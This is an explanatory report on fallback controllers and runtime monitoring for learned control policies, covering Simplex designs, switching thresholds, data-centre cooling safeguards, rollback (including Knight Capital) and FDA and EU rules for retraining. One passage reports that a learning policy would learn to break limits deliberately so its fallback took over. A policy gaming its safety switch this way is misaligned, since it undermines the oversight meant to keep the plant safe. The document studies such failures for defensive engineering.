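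Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list while a slow, verified one stands by. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct and usually arrives quickly.

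Controlling a plant is harder because software often can't determine whether a command is correct. In Sha's design, the switch allows a command if the trusted controller could still stabilise the plant afterwards, and rejects it otherwise. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

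### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. It is smaller than the set of states within the limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

For a car, the boundary is easy to calculate. A car that is travelling at v m/s and can brake at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s with a = 5, this is 40 metres. If the switch checks the car every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres under the untrusted controller before the next check, so the switch has to act at 50 metres. If that controller could also accelerate the car at 3 m/s², the distance would grow to about 57 metres, because the car would be moving faster when it began to brake.

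The region depends on the fallback as much as on the policy. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40. Better brakes would enlarge the region and give the policy more freedom, so improving a fallback can also increase the savings.

Few plants have such a simple formula. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) automatically derives the switching conditions from a mathematical proof that the trusted controller is safe. It applies the method to a learned voltage controller for a microgrid, a small local power network. When nobody can describe the safe region in advance, software can simulate the fallback, such as a car braking hard, from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. Both methods need a model of the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee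 fails if the real system differs significantly from the model.

In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents this approach, called runtime assurance, as an alternative to proving a complex function safe during its design. It covers how to determine the safe boundaries that the monitor enforces. These boundaries must lie inside the recoverable region, or the backup may take over too late. The standard also requires the protective components to meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. The most demanding checks therefore apply to the monitor, switch and backup, which are simpler than the function they guard. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies an earlier edition of the standard to learned components. The architecture should keep any surprising behavior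 by these components from affecting safety.

### How early the switch must act

In a server room, a single temperature can mark the edge of the recoverable region. Suppose the cold aisle must not exceed 27°C, and a bad policy can warm it by 0.2°C a minute. The monitor takes up to five minutes to detect that the temperature has crossed the switching threshold, and the fallback takes four more to halt the rise. The air can warm by 0.2 × (5 + 4) = 1.8°C in that time, so the threshold must be no higher than 27 − 1.8 = 25.2°C.

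| Minutes after the air reaches 25.2°C | Latest stage reached | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The air crosses the switching threshold | 25.2°C |
| 5 | The monitor declares the crossing and the fallback starts | 26.2°C |
| 9 | The fallback has halted the rise | 27.0°C |

In general, the switching threshold is L − r(d + h), where L is the limit, r is the rate of rise, d is the detection time and h is the time the fallback needs to halt the rise. The calculation assumes the air keeps warming at the full rate until the ninth minute. If the rise slowed steadily after the fallback started, the air would peak at 26.6°C, which leaves a little room for sensor error.

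The threshold must be calculated from the fastest credible rate of warming, not the average. If a fan failure could warm the air by 0.5°C a minute, the threshold would be 22.5°C, which may be below the room's normal temperature. In that case, the fallback would have to be in control all the time unless the operator had faster detection, a quicker fallback or extra cooling that starts automatically.

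In the three-computer version of Simplex, one computer controls the plant while the other two check it. Sha and colleagues prove that a new computer takes over within two sampling periods after a violation becomes detectable. With readings every minute, the detection time in the server room would fall from five minutes to two, and the threshold would rise to 25.8°C.

Designers often omit this calculation. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods for designing backup controllers because they set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course. Even if a fallback always restores safety eventually, the room may overheat first.

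### Google's safeguards of 2018

Google's data centres were an early large-scale test of automatic fallback for a learned controller. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind and Google moved from AI recommendations, which staff had carried out by hand since 2016, to direct AI control of cooling. Every five minutes, cloud software read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the chosen action to the data centre.

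Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, most of them in a single sentence. The right-hand column gives the failure that each plausibly addresses.

| Safeguard | Failure |
|---|---|
| Estimating uncertainty and dropping low-confidence actions | The software has little experience of an action |
| Two-layer checking of actions | A command breaks a limit |
| Continuous monitoring | The plant breaks a limit although the commands were allowed |
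| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Nobody reacts to a violation in time |
| Smooth transfer during failover | The handover itself disturbs the plant |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost connection goes unnoticed |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | The plant has to run without the AI |
| Human override | Staff see a problem that the software missed |

In the two-layer check, the cloud software compared each action with the operators' list of limits, and the data centre's own control system then checked it against a separate set, so a fault in the cloud could not remove the local limits. The engineers also kept the policy within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it later.

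Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The baseline is the plant's performance before AI control, so other changes over the period could account for part of the gain. Gamble and Gao don't say how often the failover acted or what the neutral state was. Luo and colleagues' 2022 trial is a more detailed account of this line of work, but it covers two other sites, so it doesn't show how the data-centre system has performed since 2018.

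#### Smooth transfer

Switching controllers can itself cause harm. If the policy runs a pump at 60% speed and the old controller would run it at 85%, an instant jump could send a pressure surge through the pipes. Raising the speed by 5 percentage points a minute avoids the surge but takes five minutes. If halting the temperature rise in the server room then took seven minutes instead of four, the switching threshold would have to drop from 25.2 to 24.6°C.

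Simplex replaces one software component with another in stages. The new component starts, receives live data and computes outputs that the system doesn't yet use. Once these outputs have settled, the system turns off the old component and starts using the new one's outputs. This works well for a planned upgrade, but an emergency leaves no time to wait. The fallback should therefore run on live data the whole time the policy is in control, so that its outputs have already settled when it has to take over.

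Many old controllers add up past temperature errors and increase the cooling as the sum grows. While the policy is in control, the old controller's commands have no effect, so the sum can grow for weeks. When the old controller takes over, it may immediately command full cooling. The usual remedy is to keep resetting the sum so that the controller's first command would match the plant's current setting.

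### What should trigger the switch

The switch can react to a measured breach, to a predicted one or to the policy's own uncertainty.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured breach | Needs no model of the policy or the plant | Acts only after conditions have worsened |
| Predicted breach | Leaves more time to act | Depends on the forecast |
| Uncertainty | Can act before any indicator changes | Unfamiliar conditions may be harmless, and a confident policy may be wrong |

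#### Measured breaches

In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019), Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested an automatic fallback on a policy that kept learning while it distributed requests among ten simulated servers. When the longest queue exceeded 100 requests, a simple rule took over and sent each new request to the shortest queue.

The researchers changed the workload suddenly three times, once by doubling the rate of requests. Each time, the policy quickly pushed the queue past 100 and the fallback rule took over. The queue never reached 300, and response times stayed under the 100-millisecond target. Without a fallback, the same changes made the system collapse. Because the queue could still grow well past 100 after the fallback was triggered, the threshold had to be far below the queue length that would break the response-time target.

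A policy that learns during operation can learn to trigger its fallback. In work by Mao and colleagues, the fallback was a simple rule that earned better rewards early in training than the policy's nearly random choices. The policy would therefore have learned to violate the limit quickly so that the rule took over. Mao and colleagues prevented this by adding an extra penalty for every moment the fallback was active.

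#### Predicted failures

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) train several neural networks on past attempts to estimate how close a robot arm's policy is to completing its current task. If the estimate shows that the policy is losing progress, a planner simulates possible movements, carries out a short correction and returns control to the policy.

To reduce false alarms, the monitor averages its three latest estimates and is very tolerant for about the first three seconds, when even successful attempts look far from completion.

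In 300 trials on each of ten simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%, and on a real robot arm it rose from 40% to 60%. Crosby and colleagues also count the attempts that an intervention spoiled, since an unnecessary correction can ruin a task that the policy would have finished. They trained and tested the monitor under the same kinds of disturbance, so the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The planner relies on a learned simulation and has no safety guarantee, so it would be a poor final safeguard for a power network or a chiller.

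#### A calibrated uncertainty threshold

An uncertainty score needs a threshold, but its raw values have no obvious meaning. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, calibrates the threshold on data not used to train the policy. The policy controls generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated local power network. The fallback is a conventional optimisation that finds the cheapest settings for the current period within the network's limits.

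Zhang uses several neural networks to predict the range of future rewards after each action. The fallback takes over only when the networks disagree, which suggests that they lack experience of the situation. Variation in rewards caused by the weather and electricity prices does not trigger it, because that variation remains however much the policy learns.

Zhang sets the threshold by collecting critical states, in which the policy does much worse than a reference policy, and choosing what share of them the trigger may miss. Suppose ten critical states have scores of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 15. If the trigger may miss 10% of them, the threshold can be 4, which misses only the state that scored 2. If it may miss 20%, the threshold can be 5, which also misses the state that scored 4.

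| Tolerated misses | Test episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed in critical states |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The excess constraint cost measures how much worse the policy's voltage and overload violations are than the reference policy's. The fallback removed most of this excess, but it took over in at least three episodes out of five. Because Zhang tested many deliberately unusual conditions, such as demand surges and false sensor readings, these results don't show how often the fallback would act on ordinary days. An operator would need to know that rate to judge whether the policy was still worth running.

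The score was only slightly better than simple statistical methods at telling unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones, but it was much better at predicting harm. Its rank correlation with the policy's loss of reward was 0.61 (1 is a perfect match), while the simpler scores had slightly negative correlations. Its correlation with constraint cost was 0.46, compared with at most 0.11 for the simpler scores. This is good evidence for choosing a score by how well it predicts harm, since handing over control based on novelty alone would cause many needless handovers.

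The method assumes that the critical states used for calibration resemble those the policy will meet, and that a good reference policy exists for them. Scores from separately trained models aren't comparable, so the operator has to recalibrate after every retraining. Networks trained on the same records can also agree on a wrong prediction, as Luo and colleagues found in their cooling models. The operator should therefore keep a trigger based on measurements as a backup to the uncertainty score. The score could be used to narrow the policy's permitted range, while a measured or predicted breach could switch control to the fallback.

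### A wrapper that keeps the fallback's guarantee

Some fallbacks are proven to reach a goal, such as bringing a vehicle to its destination and keeping it there. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) shows how to add a learned policy without losing that guarantee. The paper's software, CALF-Wrapper, uses the policy's critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from the current state.

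The wrapper keeps a record of the critic's estimate and lets the policy act only if the latest estimate beats the record by a fixed amount. Suppose the record is −100 and the required improvement is 5. An estimate of −94 lets the policy act and becomes the new record. If the next estimate is −92, it is only 2 better, so the fallback acts and the record stays at −94. When an estimate falls short, the wrapper may still let the policy act, with a probability that shrinks over time. By default, the fallback always acts once the system is in the goal region.

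The proof relies on the policy getting only a finite number of turns. If the estimate starts at −100 and can't exceed 0, it can improve by 5 at most 20 times. Random turns are limited too, averaging at most 50 if their probability starts at 50% and shrinks by 1% at each step. Eventually the fallback acts at every step and takes the system to the goal, as it would have done alone.

The theorem requires the critic's output to have an upper limit, which the software can impose by capping it. It also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every starting state, including any state the system is in when the policy hands over control. In four simulated environments, Malaniya and colleagues found that the wrapper could perform well while its observed rate of reaching the goal was the highest possible.

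The guarantee covers reaching the goal, but Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper doesn't prevent the system from violating limits along the way. A vehicle could reach its destination after driving through a forbidden area. The wrapper is also suited to tasks that end. In a building that needs cooling all year, the fallback would eventually take control permanently unless the operator restarted the count, and the theorem doesn't cover repeated restarts.

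### Flapping between controllers

Flapping is repeated switching between the policy and the fallback. It happens easily when the same threshold triggers both the switch to the fallback and the return to the policy. In the server room, the policy warms the air past 25.2°C, the fallback cools it to just below, the policy returns and the air warms again. Each handover can disturb the plant and add wear.

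The first fix is to set separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and returning to the policy. Suppose the policy loses control at 25.2°C and regains it at 24.2°C. If the air warms by 0.2°C a minute under the policy, cools at the same rate under the fallback, and detection is immediate, a full cycle takes ten minutes. This stops the rapid switching that sensor noise causes, but a bad policy would still lose control 144 times a day.

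A minimum wait before the policy returns reduces the number of handovers further. If the fallback must keep control for at least two hours, the policy can lose control only about 11 or 12 times a day. The wait should match the slowest equipment, such as the chillers with a two-hour limit in Luo and colleagues' trial. It must apply only to the policy's return, because delaying the policy's removal would prolong the harm.

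Even 11 handovers a day suggest that something is wrong. Because the fallback is in control during the wait, a normal temperature shows only that the fallback works. The operator can also require evidence that the policy has recovered before returning control to it, such as a low uncertainty score or sensible commands in shadow mode. Another option is to cap automatic returns at three a day, after which the fallback stays in control until an engineer finds the cause.

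These precautions can do more harm than good where switching has almost no drawbacks. Mao and colleagues' request-routing rule returns control to the learned policy as soon as the queues are short again, and a two-hour wait would lose most of the policy's benefit.

### When the fallback is not safe

All of this depends on the fallback working, and an old controller can go out of date while the policy runs the plant. If a server room's heat output has grown by 30% since engineers last tuned the old rule, the rule may provide too little cooling. The operator should update the fallback whenever the equipment changes and run it regularly. In the mobile company's plan, two districts stay on the hand-written rule, which helps because engineers would notice there if the rule stopped working well.

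A verified fallback can also fail when equipment breaks. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) extend Simplex to handle physical failures, which can change the plant so much that the original trusted controller no longer suits it. They add uncertainty monitoring to the usual boundary check and use a backup controller designed to tolerate such changes. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance and relies instead on checks while the system runs. This allows more capable backups but makes safety depend more on those checks.

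The fallback may also take over in a state that it would never have produced. For example, a hand-written cooling rule that always keeps two chillers running has never started with all of them off. Mao and colleagues require a fallback to restore safety from any state, however "messed-up". Their own rule does so only if the servers have enough capacity for the incoming requests. Otherwise, the queues keep growing under any routing rule.

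Engineers can test this by taking states from the policy's records, starting the fallback from each one in a simulator and checking that it stays within the limits. States near the switching threshold matter most, because the fallback will usually start there. The test can use the same standard as the monitor's acceptance test, which requires no failures in 59 randomly chosen states. Each run should be long enough to reveal delayed problems. Zhang's fallback, for example, optimises one period at a time, so it could meet every limit in the afternoon and leave the batteries empty for the evening peak.

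The fallback and the policy may also share a fault. If a false sensor reading causes the policy to choose the wrong settings, a fallback optimisation that uses the same reading will choose the wrong settings too. A neutral state that needs no readings is then safer, provided it is safe under the current load. The default power setting in Wadud and colleagues' simulation did not meet that condition.

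A fallback can't undo some kinds of harm. Waking a cell doesn't complete an emergency call that failed ten minutes earlier, and cooling a damaged server doesn't repair it. In Sha's sorting example, the slow program can always recover because the fast one can't delete items. An operator can likewise block irreversible commands before they reach the equipment. Some systems have no adequate fallback. Mao and colleagues give the example of self-driving vehicles, since even stopping can be dangerous on a fast road. A learned policy in such a system needs much stronger evidence of safety before it takes control, because the operator can't count on a handover to correct its mistakes.

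## Rolling back, revising and readmitting the policy

Once the fallback has taken over, the operator has to decide what to do with the policy, from tightening one setting to withdrawing the policy for good. The choice depends on how far the harm has spread and on its cause, which could be a new version of the policy, a change in the network or faulty data.

| Response | Evidence that calls for it | Who decides at the mobile company |
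|---|---|---|
| Tighten a setting | An indicator is close to its limit | Software, within a range set in advance |
| Halt the policy in one area | A breach in that area while others are normal | Software |
| Restore an earlier version | The harm began with a new version, and areas on the old version are unaffected | Engineer on duty, following a rehearsed procedure |
| Retrain | Every version does badly because traffic or equipment has changed | Head of radio operations, with the hand-written rule in control meanwhile |
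| Withdraw the policy | Breaches in many areas, an unknown cause, unreliable measurements or repeated failures | Anyone on duty for the immediate stop, head of radio operations for a permanent one |

Entel Peru's step-back rule, which lowers the load threshold after one bad indicator, is an example of the mildest response.

Restoring an earlier version helps only if the new version caused the harm. Suppose the company installs version 12 in half of its districts, and dropped calls there reach 0.58%. If the rate is 0.41% in the districts still on version 11, the company should restore version 11. If it is 0.57% there too, restoring version 11 would barely reduce dropped calls, and the company should check the two districts that stay on the hand-written rule. If their rate is 0.40%, the policy probably no longer suits the network, but a rate of 0.56% would mean that the cause is probably outside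 the policy.

Reducing the policy's control should require less authority than extending it. A needless night under the old rule costs the company $600 in lost savings, so an engineer shouldn't have to wake a manager before switching back to it. Spotify makes a similar case for automatic rollback, arguing that manual rollback depends on somebody watching and works poorly at 3 a.m. on a Saturday.

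### Ericsson's energy orchestrator

Ericsson offers a program that halts energy saving in a small area. The operator sets thresholds for indicators such as dropped calls, throughput, delay and voice quality. When an indicator deteriorates in a cell, the program checks whether an energy-saving feature is active in that cell or any of its neighbours. If so, it halts the feature and keeps it off for some time. Ericsson lists the program as working without human intervention but not as using AI, so its rules are hand-written. The same design could guard a learned policy.

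The halt should include the neighbours because displaced users can cause a problem outside the sleeping cell. Including them also costs little. If the policy saves $600 a night across 300 cells, or $2 per cell, halting it in one cell and six neighbours for a night costs $14. A needless halt of the whole district costs as much as about 42 of these local halts, so the company can act locally on much weaker evidence. But if several separate groups of cells deteriorate on the same night, they probably have a common cause, and the company should halt the policy across the whole district.

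A damaged antenna would trigger the same halt, but if an indicator stays bad after all the cells have woken, the cause is probably something other than cell sleep. Ericsson's product page doesn't specify how long the bar lasts or what the program does if the indicator stays bad.

Ericsson also argues that operators can choose more aggressive energy-saving settings because the program handles any problems. But if each problem lasts 45 minutes before the program corrects it, and the new settings raise the number of problems from five to ten a night, customers in the affected cells experience 7.5 hours of poor service instead of 3.75. The operator should therefore count the time spent in breach, even when every breach ends automatically.

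### What a rollback has to restore

Rollback is easy in the apps Spotify describes because both versions of a feature are already installed, and a switch called a feature flag determines which one a user gets. Setting the new version's share of users to 0% gives everyone the old version on their next request. When a policy controls equipment, more of its effects remain after rollback.

| What to restore | What can happen otherwise |
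|---|---|
| The model | The new version keeps making the decisions |
| Settings, such as load thresholds and action limits | The old model runs with numbers tuned for the new one |
| Data formats | The old model misreads its inputs |
| State of the equipment | The old model starts from a state it has never met |
| The monitor's baseline | The monitor treats the bad period as normal |

Engineers can easily forget about data formats when they roll back a model. Suppose version 11 expects a cell's load as a percentage, from 0 to 100, and version 12 expects a fraction, from 0 to 1. If engineers changed the data feed for version 12 and now restore only the model, the feed will report a cell at 85% load as 0.85. Version 11 will read this as less than 1% and put one of the busiest cells in the district to sleep. A range check would not catch the error, because 0.85 is a possible percentage. To prevent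 this, the company should store the model, its settings and a description of its inputs as one package, and restore them together.

Rolling back the policy does not restore the equipment to its earlier state. If version 12 has put 60 cells to sleep and version 11 never allowed more than 30, the safest course is to wake all the cells, wait for users to spread out again and then start version 11. Some changes take longer to reverse. A building's concrete floors may need a day to cool, and an empty battery stays empty until there is spare power to charge it.

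If the monitor's baseline is a moving average, the company should also remove the bad nights from it. Four nights at 0.40% dropped calls and three at 0.70% give a weekly average of 0.53%. With a margin of 0.10 percentage points, the monitor would then allow 0.63% on the first night after the rollback, instead of 0.50%.

Even a fully restored old version of the software can fail, because the conditions it worked in may have changed. Customers may have new phones, or another program may now depend on the new version's output. The company should therefore rehearse a rollback with current data rather than assume that last month's version is still safe.

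### Knight Capital

In 2012 a rollback made a software failure worse at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The software was a router, hand-written rather than learned, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

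Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. The function counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which, if run, would now keep sending orders after filling the customer's order.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. Because the programme did not begin until 1 August, Knight could not see during the installation how the servers would handle the programme's orders.

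When the market opened that day, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started the old Power Peg code, which kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and it lost over $460 million.

#### A limit without a stop

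The unwanted positions built up in an account with a declared limit of $2 million. Knight had not linked this limit to any control that could stop the router. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. But the monitoring tool sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind during heavy trading and gave inaccurate figures. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

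From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

#### The rollback

Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so after this rollback they started Power Peg on those seven servers as well as on the one that already had the fault.

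The old software had been harmless as long as no order carried the flag. To restore that condition, Knight would also have had to stop accepting orders for the new programme. Disconnecting the router would have been even safer because it required no diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

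A mobile company could make the same mistake with version 12. If its engineers restore version 11 before they know the cause, they may replace a working version with one that misreads its inputs. They should first return the district to the hand-written rule or wake every cell, then investigate.

The SEC also names two simple checks that Knight lacked. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and software could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Comparing orders does not require knowing about Power Peg, so it could also have caught other faults.

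### Readmitting the policy

Readmission begins with a diagnosis, which must explain both why the harm occurred and why the safeguards did not stop it. Knight had missed an opportunity to examine its safeguards after an incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

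Suppose a stuck load counter caused the policy to put a crowded cell to sleep, and the monitor took two hours to declare a breach. Replacing the counter fixes that cell. For a broader correction, operators would compare every counter with the number of calls its cell carries and find out why the monitor took so long.

Engineers then replay the breach, first running the failed version on the recorded inputs to check that it makes the same harmful decisions. If it doesn't, the recording lacks something that contributed to the failure, and passing the replay is little evidence that a revised version fixes the problem. Like shadow running, a replay cannot show the effects of the revised policy's decisions, though a simulator can estimate some of them.

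The night of the breach should not be in the revised policy's training data, or the policy may have learned to handle only that night. If engineers need the night for training because such events are rare, they can test the policy on altered versions of it in which the crowd arrives an hour later or in another district.

A revised policy also needs a new staged release, since its predecessor's good record doesn't apply to it. The stage it starts from should depend on what has changed. A retrained model returns to shadow running. If engineers have only replaced a counter, the policy could restart in a few live cells.

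#### Limiting repeated attempts

Each trial gives a harmful policy another chance to pass by luck. If a trial passes a harmful policy 5% of the time, and engineers retry with a small revision after every failure, the chance that at least one of five harmful versions passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The company could allow three attempts and divide the 5% between them, giving each trial an error rate of 1.67%. After three failures, the project would need a new design and a new approval.

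A limit on attempts also applies to policies that pass their trials but keep causing breaches. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one night in 100, and false alarms are independent, only about one 30-night month in 300 would have three or more. Three breaches in a month are therefore good evidence of a real problem, even if engineers have found a plausible excuse for each. Spotify similarly warns that repeated automatic rollbacks may treat only the symptoms, and that the feature itself may need rethinking. This limit has to cover months and successive versions, whereas the caps on flapping count handovers within a day.

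### Automatic retraining after drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in what those data imply. Operators often retrain on a fixed schedule or when a measure of drift passes a threshold. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested whether software could learn when to retrain. Their model uses a stream of 120,000 flight records to predict whether a flight will arrive more than 15 minutes late. After every batch of 200 flights, the software either updates the model on that batch or waits. It learns from the results of earlier updates, with a penalty subtracted from its reward for each update and for the computing time the update takes.

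The table shows averages over six runs. The F1 score combines the share of predicted delays that were real with the share of real delays that the model found. A perfect score is 1. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on late and punctual flights, so guessing scores 0.5.

| When the model updates | Share of batches with an update | F1 score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten batches | 9.9% | 0.172 | 0.509 |
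| After high drift in three batches in a row | 11.5% | 0.155 | 0.500 |
| When the learned schedule chooses | 1.6% | 0.207 | 0.506 |

The learned schedule had the highest F1 score and used 88% less computing time for updates than the fixed schedule. It also scored higher than a fixed schedule with about the same number of updates, so the gain came partly from better timing. Delaying the true results by up to ten batches hardly changed how often it updated.

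These results only weakly support automatic retraining, because the model barely beat guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 score of about 0.30 over the whole stream, higher than any schedule in the table. The comparison with no retraining scores zero on every measure, including balanced accuracy, where a constant answer would score 0.5. The test therefore can't show whether retraining was better than keeping a good model unchanged. It also used recorded data, so no decision affected a real system.

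In a second experiment, which is more informative about the risks, Valli V and Ji rewarded the scheduler for improving plain accuracy instead of the F1 score. It made about 169 updates instead of about 8, and the F1 score fell from 0.229 to 0.181. Most flights are punctual, so accuracy mainly reflects the model's performance on punctual flights. A learned retraining schedule is itself a learned policy, so it is also vulnerable to a badly chosen reward.

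Retraining can also make a policy treat a fault as normal. If load counters in 20 cells stick at 3%, a drift detector registers the change and triggers retraining on a week of false readings. Those readings are then normal for the new version, so the warning stops even though the counters are still stuck. Retraining on data collected during a breach has a similar problem, because a bad policy was controlling the network at the time.

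The automatic part of retraining should therefore end with a candidate version. Software can detect drift, check the data, and train and test the candidate without human involvement, but the candidate should replace the current version only after it has passed the same tests as any other revision. Repeating the full approval would be slow for a policy that retrains every month, so regulators have developed ways to approve some changes in advance.

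### Changes approved in advance

#### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts for devices that use AI:

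- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them, and whether software will make them automatically.
- **Modification protocol.** This covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how users will learn of the update.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, and describes the benefits, the risks and the combined effect of all the changes.

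If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not make the change. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan may face legal action. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The new version includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

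One example in the 2024 issue is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms, while sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software detects, stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

The FDA does not specify the numbers. For example, if the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin 2 percentage points, the whole plausible range for the retrained version's sensitivity would have to lie above 88%.

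In a second scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan doesn't cover it and contains no method for testing it. The manufacturer therefore needs a new application, although the software has improved. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings needs a new application even though the plan covers the change, because it has to test the software against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

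The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version to guard against bio-creep, a slow decline in performance over successive versions.

The guidance says less about rollback. Its appendix suggests that manufacturers consider whether to have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, but it doesn't describe what such a plan should contain. A manufacturer could use the list above of things to restore.

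#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers to have high-risk systems assessed before they go on the market. A substantially modified system counts as new and must be assessed again. However, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them covered by the original assessment. Article 43(4) contains this exception, and DATUREX's *Recital 128* reproduces the explanation of it.

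The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so the exception will matter in practice only once those duties apply. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The regulation also moved machinery to separate rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

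Many policies that only save energy will probably not count as high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component must either serve a safety function or be one whose failure endangers people or property. According to the regulation's introduction, systems that solely optimise performance do not serve a safety function. A policy that could leave a district unable to make emergency calls might still meet the definition because its failure could endanger people.

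Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could discourage a provider from correcting an old policy, because a significant redesign would bring the system under the full rules. The regulation doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

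The main criticism of the European approach is that its terms are unclear. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the definition of a substantial modification vague and warns that it leaves organisations uncertain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the subject. Until the guidelines settle the question, the FDA's three parts are a more useful model for an operator writing a plan.

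#### The case for and against advance approval

Advance approval lets a manufacturer correct a known weakness without waiting for another review, which matters when the weakness is affecting patients or customers. It also sets the criteria before anyone has seen the results.

The drawback is that the regulator approves a method without seeing the results. The FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under a plan are adequate, so the manufacturer tests its own product and judges whether it has passed. Outsiders may find that judgment hard to check, because public summaries can leave out trade secrets. The FDA also allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a computer crashes during the test, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to look for excuses, and repeating a test raises the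 chance of passing by luck.

A plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and its criteria can go out of date. A comparison with the original device means little if the test data come from patients unlike those in today's hospitals. The FDA therefore wants to know how newer data will supplement or replace older data.

These objections are reasons to keep plans narrow and have somebody independent check the results. The mobile company needs no regulator's permission to use the same approach for monthly retraining. An invented plan could look like this:

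| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain once a month on the latest eight weeks, with the same inputs and actions |
| Excluded data | Nights with a breach, faulty counters or missing readings |
| Tests before release | Pass replays of all past breaches, then two weeks in one district |
| Acceptance criteria | Dropped calls at most 0.10 percentage points above the original baseline and 0.03 above the previous version, including uncertainty |
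| Independent check | An engineer outside the project keeps the test data and runs the tests |
| Failure | Keep the current version, record the result and wait for the next month |
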